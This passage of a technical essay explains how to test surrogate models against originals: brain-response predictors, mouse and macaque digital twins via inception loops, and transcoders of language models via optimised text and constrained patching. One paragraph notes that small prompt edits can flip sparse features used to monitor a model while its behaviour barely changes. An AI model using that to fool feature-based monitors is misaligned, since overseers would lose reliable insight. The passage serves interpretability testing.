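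The model was trained on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people who watched films and clips or listened to stories. It can predict the average response of a group of people who were not in its training data. In one dataset of 176 people, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of the median participant's own recording. A single person's recording contains a lot of noise and individual variation, so a model that predicts an average can match the group average better than that recording does without being especially accurate.

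For the replays, d'Ascoli and colleagues took experiments from the Individual Brain Charting dataset, a collection of standard tests that locate brain areas with particular functions. In the visual experiments, they fed TRIBE v2 images that flashed for one second every eight seconds, which is very unlike a film. They fitted the usual statistical model to the predicted signals and mapped where, for example, faces produce more activity than other images. They compared each map with the corresponding map from real participants, averaged over people and trials, in 360 regions of the cortex.

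The predicted response peaked five seconds after each image, as real fMRI signals do. The predicted maps correlated significantly with the real ones and showed the known areas for faces, places, bodies and written characters. In the language experiments, the model predicted more activity in language areas for speech than for other sounds. It also predicted that full sentences activate the left hemisphere more strongly than lists of words.

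TRIBE v2's training films contained plenty of faces, places and written words, and the AI models that supply its input can already distinguish them. The replays therefore show that TRIBE v2 can apply a familiar distinction in a new, artificial format. They offer less support for relying on its predictions in an experiment on a distinction that films rarely contain.

### Why a known result is only a positive control

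Recovering a known result from a surrogate is like running a positive control, a laboratory sample in which the effect is known to be present. A virus test that comes out negative on a sample containing the virus is broken. One that comes out positive can detect the virus, but it might also come out positive on clean samples. Similarly, recovering known results measures how often the surrogate shows effects that exist, but not how often it shows effects that don't exist.

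Suppose a surrogate shows 95% of real effects, and researchers use it to screen 1,000 new hypotheses, of which 100 are true. It will show 95 of the 100 real effects. The number of false ones depends on a rate that the positive controls never measured:

| Share of absent effects that the surrogate shows | False effects | Real effects | Chance that an effect it shows is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 95 | 84% |
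| 30% | 270 | 95 | 26% |

Both surrogates would do equally well on a replay of classic experiments. To tell them apart, a tester needs negative controls, which are experiments where the original is known to show no effect. These are harder to collect because scientists publish null results less often, and a small study that found nothing may have missed a real effect.

Even the 95% is hard to establish. If a surrogate recovers nine known effects out of nine, and we treat them as a random sample, its true rate could still be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. But famous effects are not a random sample. They became famous partly because they are large and easy to reproduce, while a new hypothesis often concerns a smaller effect. The developers also know the right answers in advance. If a model had failed to find the face area, they would probably have looked for a mistake and changed the model,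 which no one can do when the right answer is unknown. D'Ascoli and colleagues also replayed only some of the experiments in the Individual Brain Charting collection, so their success rate may not hold for the rest.

TRIBE v2 can pass such controls and still be unsuitable for a different question. To save memory, it averages the video features over all positions in the frame, which discards most of the information about where things are. This does little harm when the question is whether an image contains a face. But the first visual areas of the brain are laid out as a map of the visual field, and d'Ascoli and colleagues expect the averaging to reduce accuracy there. An experiment that compares the same face on the left and right of the screen would probably fail in the model, even if the face area shows up clearly in the replays.

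A prediction is better evidence when nobody could have known the outcome in advance. The researcher runs a new experiment on the surrogate and writes down the result before running the same experiment on the original. If the researcher picks experiments at random from a stated class, including some where the surrogate predicts no effect, the outcomes give a direct estimate of how often its predictions are right within that class. This takes minutes with a language model but requires another recording session with a mouse, and it is no longer possible with the MICrONS mouse.

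## Testing on inputs optimised on the surrogate

An optimised input is found by searching for an input that makes some quantity in the surrogate as large or as small as possible. For a digital twin, it might be the picture for which the twin predicts the strongest response from one neuron. Showing the neuron that picture tests the prediction against a response nobody knew in advance. This is also a harder test than showing it a new natural image, because the search favours inputs for which the surrogate's prediction is too high.

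### Why the top candidate disappoints

Suppose 1,000 candidate images would all evoke a true response of 1.0, and the twin's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a random image, the error is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is 0.16. But the largest of 1,000 such errors lies about 3.24 standard deviations above zero on average, so the predicted response to the top-ranked image is about

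$$1.0 + 3.24 \times 0.2 \approx 1.65.$$

When the experimenter shows the neuron the image with the highest predicted response, it responds at 1.0. The surrogate's overestimate grows slowly with the size of the search. The highest prediction is about 1.31 with 10 candidate images and 1.97 with a million.

In practice, the true responses also vary between images. Suppose they have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors are unrelated to them. The top-ranked of 1,000 images then has a predicted response of about 1.92 and a true response of about 1.46. A perfect twin would have found an image with a true response of 1.65. The search has still found a good image, but only half of the predicted gain over the average is real.

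A twin could avoid this inflation by keeping its predictions closer to the mean. If it halved every predicted deviation from the mean in the last example, it would predict 1.46 for the top image and be right on average. Training on squared error or Poisson loss favours such predictions, so a well-trained twin may not overpredict much when the candidates are natural images like those in its training set. The training does not enforce this on other images.

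Most searches move to inputs outside the training set. A program starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most increases the predicted response. The prediction is the true response plus the surrogate's error, so each step can raise either one, and the search may end at a narrow peak in the prediction that is absent from the true response.

Averaging the predictions of several networks helps if their errors differ. With four twins whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the best of the 1,000 identical images has a predicted response of 1.32 instead of 1.65. If the errors of any two twins have a correlation of 0.5, the predicted response is 1.51. Networks trained on the same recordings probably share many of their errors, so 1.51 is more realistic than 1.32.

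A search on the surrogate also can't find the opposite error, where an image excites the neuron strongly but the surrogate predicts a weak response. Finding these images requires a search on the neuron itself. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes a macaque experiment in which a program shows a block of images, scores each by the neuron's firing rate, and uses the scores to propose the next block. This method needs no surrogate, but every candidate image takes recording time.

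### The inception loop

Neuroscientists call the full cycle of recording, modelling, synthesis and retesting an inception loop. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran it on the primary visual cortex (V1) of five mice:

1. On the first day, they recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each awake mouse while it saw 5,000 natural images once and another 100 images ten times.
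2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, in four copies with different random starting weights. They also trained a linear version of the network by removing the nonlinear steps from its core.
3. For 150 neurons per mouse, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to increase the predicted response, averaging the gradient over the four copies. The result is the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI.
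4. On later days, they located the same neurons in a three-dimensional scan of the tissue and showed the mouse the MEIs and control images, with the same average brightness and contrast.
5. They compared each neuron's response to its MEI with its response to the controls.

The four controls came from rival accounts of what such neurons prefer. The first was the best image according to the linear model. The second was the best Gabor patch, a striped pattern that textbooks treat as the ideal stimulus for V1. The other two were cropped and full versions of the photograph that the network ranked highest for each neuron, out of 5,000 new photographs cropped to the MEI's outline. Only one of the five mice saw the Gabor patches and the photographs, and it saw each photograph in both versions.

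| Control image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the MEI | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's best image | 750 in five mice | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 in one mouse | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 in one mouse | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 in one mouse | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, so the result is good evidence that many of these neurons prefer something more complex than stripes. The cropped photograph is the fairest control. The network also ranked it highly, so its predicted response may be inflated too, though less than the MEI's because the search for it covered only 5,000 candidates. The MEI still drew a stronger response than the photograph in 76% of neurons.

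These results don't show that an MEI is the best possible image for its neuron, because optimising on the network could have missed a better one. Walker and colleagues also selected the neurons, keeping those with reliable responses that both models predicted reasonably well, then taking the 150 for which the nonlinear network had the largest advantage over the linear one. This is a sensible way to find neurons with complex preferences, but it makes the nonlinear network more likely to outperform the linear model than it would be in a random sample of V1 neurons.

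Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used synthesised images to control firing in macaque V4, a visual area beyond V1 that responds to more complex shapes. Their simpler goal, which they achieved, was to push one recording site above the highest firing rate it reached on natural images. They only partly achieved the harder goal of making one site in a group of 5 to 40 fire strongly while the others stayed quiet, and they describe the method as "not yet perfect".

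The group test is harder for the surrogate to pass because the search can exploit more errors. An image can score well because the model overestimates activity at the chosen site or underestimates it at any of the others. A model that had learned only which images excite V4 in general could pass the single-site test, but it would fail the group test because all the sites would respond together.

### Different images that should work equally well

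An MEI shows one image that a neuron responds to strongly. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, asked how much one can change the image without losing the response. They trained the same kind of network on V1 recordings from 14 mice, with a median CC_norm of 0.71 on held-out photographs. For each neuron they then searched for 20 varied exciting inputs (VEIs), images as different from one another as possible that should all still excite it. The search minimised

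$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{MEI}}},\, 0\right) - \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(I_i, I_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$ and $d$ is the distance between two images in pixel space. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response is below 85% of the MEI's. The second rewards the distance between the two most similar images, which stops the set from collapsing into a few clusters. They used the largest $\lambda$ that kept all 20 predictions above 85%.

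The VEIs evoked 75% of the MEI's response on average in 500 neurons from eight mice, ten percentage points below the predicted 85%. The difference was statistically significant. A smaller experiment with 149 neurons found 74%, but the difference from 85% was not significant, so a tester with only that sample might have concluded that the twin was accurate. The shortfall directly measures how much the twin overpredicts responses to the VEIs relative to the MEI. If the twin overpredicts both by the same factor, the factor cancels in the ratio.

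The shortfall matters less than it might seem, because the claim is that very different images still excite the neuron. As controls, Ding, Tran and colleagues made images by changing the MEI in random directions and picked natural image patches that resembled it. Both were closer to the MEI in pixel space than any of the VEIs, but they evoked only 55% and 63% of the VEIs' response, respectively. The network had therefore found particular image changes that the neuron tolerates. The activity of the recorded V1 neurons also differed between VEIs, and a classifier used it to identify which of two VEIs the mouse was seeing with a median accuracy of 80%.

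Many neurons showed what Ding, Tran and colleagues call bipartite invariance. Such a neuron requires a fixed pattern in one part of its receptive field, but any piece of a certain texture will do in the other part. To test this, the researchers combined the fixed part of the MEI with random pieces of a synthesised texture. These images evoked 86% of the response to the VEIs, while images made entirely of texture evoked only 31%.

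Other conclusions in the same study rest on predictions alone:

| Conclusion | Evidence from living mice | Evidence from surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Varied images excite the same neuron | Responses of 500 neurons in eight mice | The search that produced the images |
| The neuron needs a fixed pattern in one part and a texture in the other | Responses to recombined and masked images | The division into two parts |
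| Neurons prefer the boundaries of objects | None from showing the boundary images | Predicted responses to more than a million pieces of bird photographs |
| In the MICrONS mouse, neurons tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them input | The wiring, from electron microscopy | The tolerance of every neuron |

An experimenter could still test the third conclusion by showing the bird photographs to mice, but could not test the fourth because the tissue is gone. Ding, Tran and colleagues started from the twin of the MICrONS mouse that Wang and colleagues had fitted to video. They ran this twin on still photographs, trained a second network to imitate its responses, and searched for VEIs using the second network. The measured tolerance of each MICrONS neuron therefore depends on two surrogates.

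They checked this chain in three other mice, in which they could record responses to both videos and photographs. VEIs from the two-step method evoked 80% of the MEI's response, again a little below the predicted 85%. They also computed a diversity index for each neuron, which measures how much its VEIs differ. The two-step method's index had a correlation of 0.46 with the index from a network trained directly on the mouse's responses to photographs, which leaves 79% of the variance in the direct network's index unaccounted for. These results support using the method to find exciting images more than using it to rank neurons by their tolerance.

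The wiring result depends on the ranking. It covers 19 sending neurons and 706 connected pairs. On average, the receiving neuron's diversity index was 0.16 higher than the sender's. In control pairs, whose fibres ran close together without forming a synapse, the difference was 0.14 (p = 0.04). Senders with a lower index also formed more synapses for each millimetre that their fibres ran alongside another neuron's.

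These two findings may be a single effect. Senders that form many connections have a low index and appear in more of the connected pairs, which by itself widens the average gap between sender and receiver. This fits with the receivers' average index, which did not differ between connected and control pairs. Random errors in the twin would normally weaken such a pattern rather than create one, so the result still has some value. But it would be misleading if the twin's errors were related to how a neuron is wired, and no recording from the MICrONS mouse can now rule that out.

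### Much lower accuracy on another model's images

The inception loops tested whether an optimised image drives a neuron more strongly than control images do. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested how accurately models predict the responses to a set of optimised images, and found a large drop in accuracy. They reanalysed the macaque V4 recordings of Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, which include responses to naturalistic and synthetic images. The naturalistic set has 640 images of objects, such as cars and faces, placed on unrelated photographic backgrounds. The synthetic set contains the abstract patterns that the earlier experiment produced with a model based on AlexNet, an early image classifier. The monkeys saw each image at least 31 times, so the average responses contain little noise.

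Ren and Bashivan took 38 existing networks and predicted each recording site from a weighted sum of the activations in one of a network's layers. They fitted the weights on naturalistic images only. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the results were:

| Correlation between prediction and response | Naturalistic images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% of sites | 38% of sites |
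| Below 0.4 | None | 40% of sites |

Both columns include only sites that responded consistently across repeats. There were 224 such sites for the naturalistic images and 145 for the synthetic ones, so the two groups differ. A narrower range of responses to the synthetic images could also lower the correlation. Neither explanation seems likely to account for the whole gap, which appeared in all three monkeys and across models. Depending on the network, the median correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones.

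This failure differs from the overprediction in the example with 1,000 candidates. The search exploited the errors of the AlexNet-based model and did not use ResNet50. ResNet50's low score therefore mostly reflects how unusual the pictures are, plus any errors it shares with AlexNet. A search on the ResNet50-based model might produce an even larger drop.

Perhaps ResNet50 contains the right features, but the naturalistic images were too uniform to reveal the right weights. To test this, Ren and Bashivan fitted the weights using synthetic images instead. These weights better predicted responses to other synthetic images, but predicted almost nothing about responses to naturalistic ones. The network's activations can describe V4's responses to either kind of image, but the weights that work for one kind fail on the other. Replacing the training images with optimised ones therefore doesn't solve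 the problem, and the obvious next step is to fit the weights on both kinds together and test them on a third.

The synthetic images also separated candidate models that the naturalistic ones could not. For many V4 sites, the first layer of ResNet50 predicted responses to naturalistic images almost as well as the best layer did, but later layers were often much better than the first on synthetic images. Tests on naturalistic images alone could have led a researcher to conclude that these sites compute something simple.

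Ren and Bashivan found no significant relationship between how accurately a network recognised objects and how well it performed as a surrogate on either kind of neural prediction. They measured accuracy on five standard image sets, including sketches and corrupted photographs.

Adversarially robust networks did better. Their developers train them on images with tiny alterations chosen to cause mistakes, so that the networks learn to ignore such alterations. The five networks that best predicted responses to synthetic images were all trained this way. Accuracy was highest when the training alterations were intermediate in size. Across all the networks, however, robustness to alterations did not significantly predict accuracy on the synthetic images. A robust network is therefore reasonable to try as the basis for a twin, but its robustness score can't replace a test on neurons.

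Averaging across networks closed little of the gap. An ensemble of the five best layers from each of the five best networks beat the best single network by 3.3% on naturalistic images but by only 1.6% on synthetic ones. Most of the error on synthetic images must therefore be common to the networks, even though models that predicted a site equally well often gave quite different predictions for individual images.

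The mouse studies report higher correlations on optimised images. Walker and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and observed responses to MEIs, and Ding, Tran and colleagues found a median of 0.74 for MEIs and 0.75 for VEIs. Their networks learned from the recorded neurons themselves, which may be an advantage. But they tested selected neurons in a different species and visual area, and their image sets made high correlations easier to get. Each neuron was tested on its own MEI and on many other neurons' MEIs, and most of those barely excited it. Suppose a twin's predictions for 149 images are unrelated to the responses, but both the prediction and the response for the neuron's own MEI lie 10 standard deviations above the rest. The correlation over all 150 images is then 0.40, although the twin is right about only one of them. Reporting the correlation with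 and without the neuron's own image would show whether the twin can also predict responses to the other images.

### Searches confined to natural-looking images

Experimenters usually restrict the search, because unrestricted gradients tend to fill an image with fine noise. Walker and colleagues blurred the image after each step and weakened the fine detail in the gradient. Ding, Tran and colleagues blurred the gradient and fixed the contrast at a value typical of the training photographs, so that the network did not have to predict responses to unfamiliar contrasts.

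A stronger restriction is to search the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, so that every candidate is a picture the generator can produce. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) uses BigGAN, a network that turns a category and a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The method generates 100 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, and a model of human vision predicts the brain's response to each picture. The method then selects the categories with the best average prediction and adjusts the random numbers to improve the predictions further.

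Such a restriction, called an image prior, makes the surrogate's predictions more trustworthy but the test less demanding. A surrogate may be badly wrong about checkerboards, but a search limited to pictures of dogs and teapots won't reveal this. Passing the test is therefore evidence only about images the generator can produce, so a later user who searches pixels directly can't rely on it.

The prior also affects what the neuron appears to prefer. If a neuron responds best to a plain curved texture and the generator mainly produces animals, the search might return a curled-up snake, and a reader could mistake the neuron for a snake detector. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) uses a less restricted generator that can also produce contours, spots and textures resembling no object. Running the search with both kinds of generator helps to show which parts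 of the result come from the prior. The macaque experiment that searches on the neuron itself runs one search with BigGAN and another with a generator less restricted to objects. It mixes the two sets of images at random so that responses to both are recorded under the same conditions.

For a surrogate, the equivalent check is to report the predicted and actual responses to images optimised with a strong prior, a weak prior and no prior. If the surrogate overpredicts by 5%, 15% and 60% respectively (invented figures), a reader can see how far images can depart from natural ones before the predictions become unreliable.

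### Disagreements and metamers

An MEI may be a poor way to choose between two twins, since both may predict the same strong response to it. A better method is to search for an image on which they disagree, for example by maximising $s_1(x) - s_2(x)$, and show it to the original. Golan and colleagues introduced such images, called controversial stimuli, in 2020 to test which image classifiers best predicted people's judgements.

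The advantage is that at least one model must fail. If the original's response is $f(x)$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|s_1(x) - f(x)| + |s_2(x) - f(x)| \ge |s_1(x) - s_2(x)|,$$

so the larger error is at least half the disagreement. If one twin predicts 1.6 and the other 0.4, one of them is off by at least 0.6 whatever the neuron does. The experimenter should also search for images on which the second twin predicts more than the first, because each search favours upward errors in one twin and downward errors in the other.

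Ren and Bashivan suggest using this kind of stimulus in future comparisons between models and brains. They found that equally accurate models differ on individual images, so a search for images on which models disagree should find many. But the search can only rank the models being compared. If two models share an error, they will agree on the images that would reveal it, and the search will miss those images.

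Model metamers test whether a surrogate is insensitive to the same changes in input as the original. The tester starts with a natural image and searches for a very different one that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of the surrogate. If the original responds differently to the two images, the surrogate has discarded information that the original uses. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks that process images and sound, and found that people often could not recognise those matched at late layers. VEIs apply a similar idea to one neuron's response instead of a whole layer's activations.

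Because of its structure, a transcoder gives the same output after many small changes to its input. Suppose 64 features are active at a token and the MLP's input has 2,000 numbers. A small change to the input affects the active features only through their 64 encoder vectors. The input can therefore change in at least 1,936 independent directions without altering the transcoder's output, provided that no inactive feature crosses its threshold and the transcoder has no skip connection. The original MLP has thousands of neurons and may well respond to changes in those directions. Text can produce only some of these changes, so the practical test is to search for two passages that give nearly the same feature activations and compare the original MLP's outputs on them.

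### Optimised text for language models

Sparse features are open to the reverse problem, in which a small change to the input alters the features but hardly affects the model. To look for this, a tester takes a prompt $x$ and searches for an edited prompt $x'$ that makes

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert \quad\text{large while}\quad \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $z$ is the list of feature activations and $p$ gives the original model's output probabilities. The tester also limits the number of edited tokens. Li and colleagues (2025) ran searches of this kind against sparse autoencoders. They found that small edits could often change the features, and so the apparent explanation, while the language model's own activations changed little.

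Thresholds are one likely cause. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.00. If its input falls by 2%, from 1.01 to 0.99, its activation drops from 1.01 to zero. In a TopK transcoder that keeps the 64 strongest features, an equally small change can swap the 64th and 65th. Someone who uses the presence of a feature to monitor a model would see a concept disappear although the model had barely changed.

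An unchanged output doesn't prove that the features are wrong. If someone replaces Dallas with Houston in the question about the state capital, the answer is still Austin, but the features for the city should change. The tester should also compare the original's activations at the layer the features read from. A large change in the features is suspicious if those activations barely change.

One can also run an inception loop on a transcoder feature. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the program can't adjust it gradually as it would pixels. It can instead replace tokens one at a time and keep the replacements that increase the feature's activation in the full replacement model. The tester then runs the original model on the resulting text, which takes one forward pass, and makes two comparisons.

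One is whether the feature still activates when it reads the original's MLP input. If it doesn't, errors from the transcoders in earlier layers produced the activation. The other is whether the MLP writes what the feature adds to the reconstruction. If $u$ is the feature's decoder vector scaled to length 1, the tester compares

$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \quad\text{with}\quad u \cdot \text{TC}(x)$$

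on the original's own input $x$. Suppose the feature's activation is 12 in the replacement model and 9 on the original's input, where the transcoder's output along $u$ is also 9 but the MLP's is only 4. Part of the activation then came from accumulated errors, and the transcoder also overstates what the layer does by more than a factor of two.

Ordinary passages on which the feature is about equally active make a good control. If the transcoder overstates the MLP's output on these passages too, the feature is inaccurate whenever it is strongly active. If it does so only on the optimised text, the search has found an error that natural text rarely triggers. The optimised texts will probably often be gibberish, so the tester can repeat the search with a penalty on text to which the original model assigns low probability. This penalty hides errors in the same way as an image prior.

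The transcoder scores in the earlier sections come from ordinary text, templates, image sets and image prompts, so they leave this kind of error largely unmeasured. Because the original network's output is available immediately, a tester can run the loop for thousands of features, add the failures to the transcoder's training data and search again. The second search has to start from scratch, since the old failures are now training examples and a good score on them is little evidence about the errors that remain. Walker and colleagues propose repeated passes for neurons too, but each pass takes another day of experiments on the mouse.

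## Making the same change inside the surrogate and the original

Optimised inputs are unusual, but testing with them does not interfere with either model's internal computation. People who explain a model with a surrogate usually claim more than matching outputs, for example that a feature causes an output, so changing the feature would change the output. Agreement on unaltered inputs is weak evidence for such a claim. Suppose two internal quantities, $u$ and $v$, are equal on every text anyone has tried. The original computes $2u$ and the surrogate computes $u + v$, so their outputs always match on those texts. If someone sets $u$ to zero in both models, the original's output drops to zero, but the surrogate's output only halves.

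Ameisen and colleagues test local replacement models with perturbations. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the surrogate and the original respond.

### Comparing two effects

The test has four steps:

1. Run both models on a prompt and store their activations at every layer.
2. Make the same change at the same layer and token position in both, and let the later layers recompute.
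3. In each model, subtract the stored activations from the new ones. The difference is the effect of the change.
4. At each later layer, compare the original's effect, $\Delta_o$, with the surrogate's, $\Delta_s$.

Without the subtraction, the parts of the activations that the change left alone would dominate the comparison and make almost any surrogate look good. Two scores are standard:

$$\cos = \frac{\Delta_o \cdot \Delta_s}{\lVert\Delta_o\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_s\rVert}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_s - \Delta_o \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_o \rVert^2}.$$

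The cosine compares only the directions of the two effects, while the normalised squared error also depends on their lengths. If the surrogate's effect is $\rho$ times as long as the original's, expanding the square gives

$$\text{error} = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho\cos.$$

With equal lengths and a cosine of 0.8, the error is $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$, compared with 1 for a surrogate that predicts no effect.

| Length of the surrogate's effect, relative to the original's | Error at a cosine of 0.8 |
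|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 5.20 |

A cosine of 0.8 between the changes in the two models' residual streams can overstate how well the surrogate matches the original, because the residual stream carries a perturbation forward in both models whatever the MLPs do. Suppose the perturbation has length 1, and the original's next MLP responds by adding a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it. If the surrogate's version of that MLP doesn't respond, the cosine is still $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and the normalized squared error is 0.36. A tester who compares residual streams should therefore also report the score of a surrogate whose MLPs don't respond to the perturbation, or compare the MLP outputs alone.

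### Anthropic's measurements

Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on their 18-layer model and its local replacement models. They held the attention patterns fixed in both models, and let features that had been inactive on the prompt switch on in the replacement model. They changed one token position at a time, in three ways:

| Change | How representative it is |
|---|---|
| Adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream | The replacement model is most sensitive in these directions |
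| Adding a random vector | Much of it may lie in dimensions that the model hardly uses |
| Changing an earlier feature | Ameisen and colleagues consider this the closest to what happens on ordinary text |

One layer after the change, the average cosine was about 0.8 and the average error about 0.4. For the largest CLT, with 10 million features, the cosine was between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the type of change and the layer. The two averages fit a surrogate whose effects are as long as the original's, but they also fit one whose effects are only 0.6 times as long.

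The match got worse with each layer. The directions of the two effects drifted apart gradually, but their lengths diverged so much that Ameisen and colleagues call the result catastrophic. They suspect the cause is the normalisation denominators, which the local replacement model keeps at their recorded values. If a perturbation makes the residual stream 50% longer, the original divides by a number 1.5 times as large, so every earlier contribution reaches the next MLP a third smaller, while the surrogate still divides by the old number. These mismatches multiply across layers. If the surrogate's effect outgrew the original's by 10% per layer, it would be 3.1 times as long after 12 layers, and the error would be 5.8 even if the cosine were still 0.8.

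Larger CLTs did worse on this test, with slightly less accurate directions and much less accurate lengths, even though they reconstruct activations better and match the original's outputs more often. A researcher who chose a CLT by reconstruction error and top-1 agreement would therefore pick the one whose response to an intervention is least like the original's. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's Jacobian comparison, in which most transcoder features contributed almost nothing to matching the MLP's response to small changes.

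Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosines as CLTs. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest transcoders it then grew slightly faster. The error depends on the size of the change, so for this comparison Ameisen and colleagues scaled each change at layer 5 to alter layer 6 by the same proportion.

Because attention stays fixed in both models, the test leaves out every effect that works by redirecting attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to choose its answer by attending to the option that certain features mark as correct. A surrogate could get a perfect score on the perturbation test and still miss this step.

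### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A CLT feature exists only in the surrogate, so a tester has to translate a change to the feature into a change to the original's MLP outputs. The obvious method, running the original and adding the feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to, can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 adds one unit to the output of layer 2 and one to the output of layer 3, but in the original, layer 3 produces its unit because it reads layer 2's. If the tester adds a unit at both layers, layer 3's output rises by two units instead of one.

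Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers.
2. Take the MLP outputs from an unperturbed run and alter the feature's contribution to them at each layer in the range.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and let the original recompute everything after it.

The MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change, so no effect is counted twice, but they can't pass on indirect effects either. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In its attribution graph, features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and later that promote the letter A in the right place. A range that covers those later layers blocks this indirect effect. If the range covers every layer, no MLP can respond, so the experiment doesn't test how the model reacts.

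The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so the altered feature can switch others on or off. The tester then puts the resulting state into the original. This includes the indirect effects, but only as the CLT computes them, and repeated encoding and decoding adds errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph. That seems right, because iterative patching relies on the surrogate's mechanism inside the range, which the tester wants to check.

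### Effects that are almost certain to appear

Part of a constrained-patching experiment is circular because the same multiplication gives both the prediction and the result, whatever the original's MLPs do. Suppose feature A has activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, and feature B reads the residual stream at the same token with encoder vector $e$. The graph predicts that A contributes $a\,(d \cdot e)$ to B's input. When the tester removes A, the residual stream loses $a\,d$, so B's input falls by the same amount the graph predicted.

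Ameisen and colleagues note that when attention is frozen, direct effects between features are nearly certain to appear, so only indirect effects can test the surrogate. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A is nearly certain to reduce B, and is guaranteed to if the intervention's layer range ends at the layer where B reads. The evidence therefore comes from whether C also becomes less active and the word less likely.

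In the acronym example, suppressing the "Digital" features also suppressed features for saying a word's first letter, but this result was almost certain beforehand. The drop in features for "DA" further along the path is more informative.

A harder test is to predict which wrong answer the model will give. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to "36+59=", and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the path for size stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths more strongly than the exact arithmetic.

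### Predicting ablations from the graph

To test knock-on effects more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature in a graph influences every later one. They took the absolute value of each edge, scaled the edges into each node to add up to 1, and summed over paths of every length. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

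For example, if B gets half its input from A, and C gets 0.4 of its input from B and 0.1 directly from A, then A's influence on C is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3$.

They then ablated every feature in the graphs, using constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and measured how much each downstream feature changed relative to its original activation. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence and ablation effect averaged 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graph is fairly good at showing which features matter most to which others. Influence also predicted an ablation's effect on the output better than the direct edges or the feature's activation did.

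The correlation of 0.72 doesn't show whether the graph has the right signs, because both quantities are absolute values. A graph that showed excitation wherever the original had inhibition would get the same score. The correlation also includes pairs of features with strong direct edges, for which the graph and the original are almost bound to agree. A stricter test would report the correlation separately for pairs that influence each other mainly through other features.

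### Why the case studies succeeded anyway

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decline over layers seems at odds with their case studies, where interventions mostly had the expected effects. But the case studies were easier tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of related features (a "supernode") at once and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. They also typically tried intervening at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

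Grouping features is a reasonable way to reduce error. Suppose each feature's predicted effect is 1 and the actual effects vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature then has the wrong sign 16% of the time, but the total for six features has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. However, the evidence then applies to the group and doesn't show that any one feature has the role its label suggests.

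Choosing the layer by its effect is harder to defend, because the largest of several noisy effects tends to be an overestimate, as with the top-ranked of many candidate images. Still, constrained patching requires choosing a range of layers, and a poor choice can hide a real effect. A tester could choose the range using one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, or run the same search on unrelated control features.

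The changes were also large. Ameisen and colleagues often had to multiply features' original activations by negative numbers, because setting them to zero did not meaningfully change the prediction. In the acronym example, multiplying the single feature for "say _A" by −1 had only a minor effect on the output, and they had to multiply it by −5 to see a larger effect. That change is six times as large as switching the feature off, and it puts the original model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. They suspect they needed such strong changes because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

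The case studies are therefore good evidence that certain groups of features promote certain outputs, but much weaker evidence for the individual edges in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that ideally one could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature, and that their tests fall well short of this.

### Replications and results from 2026

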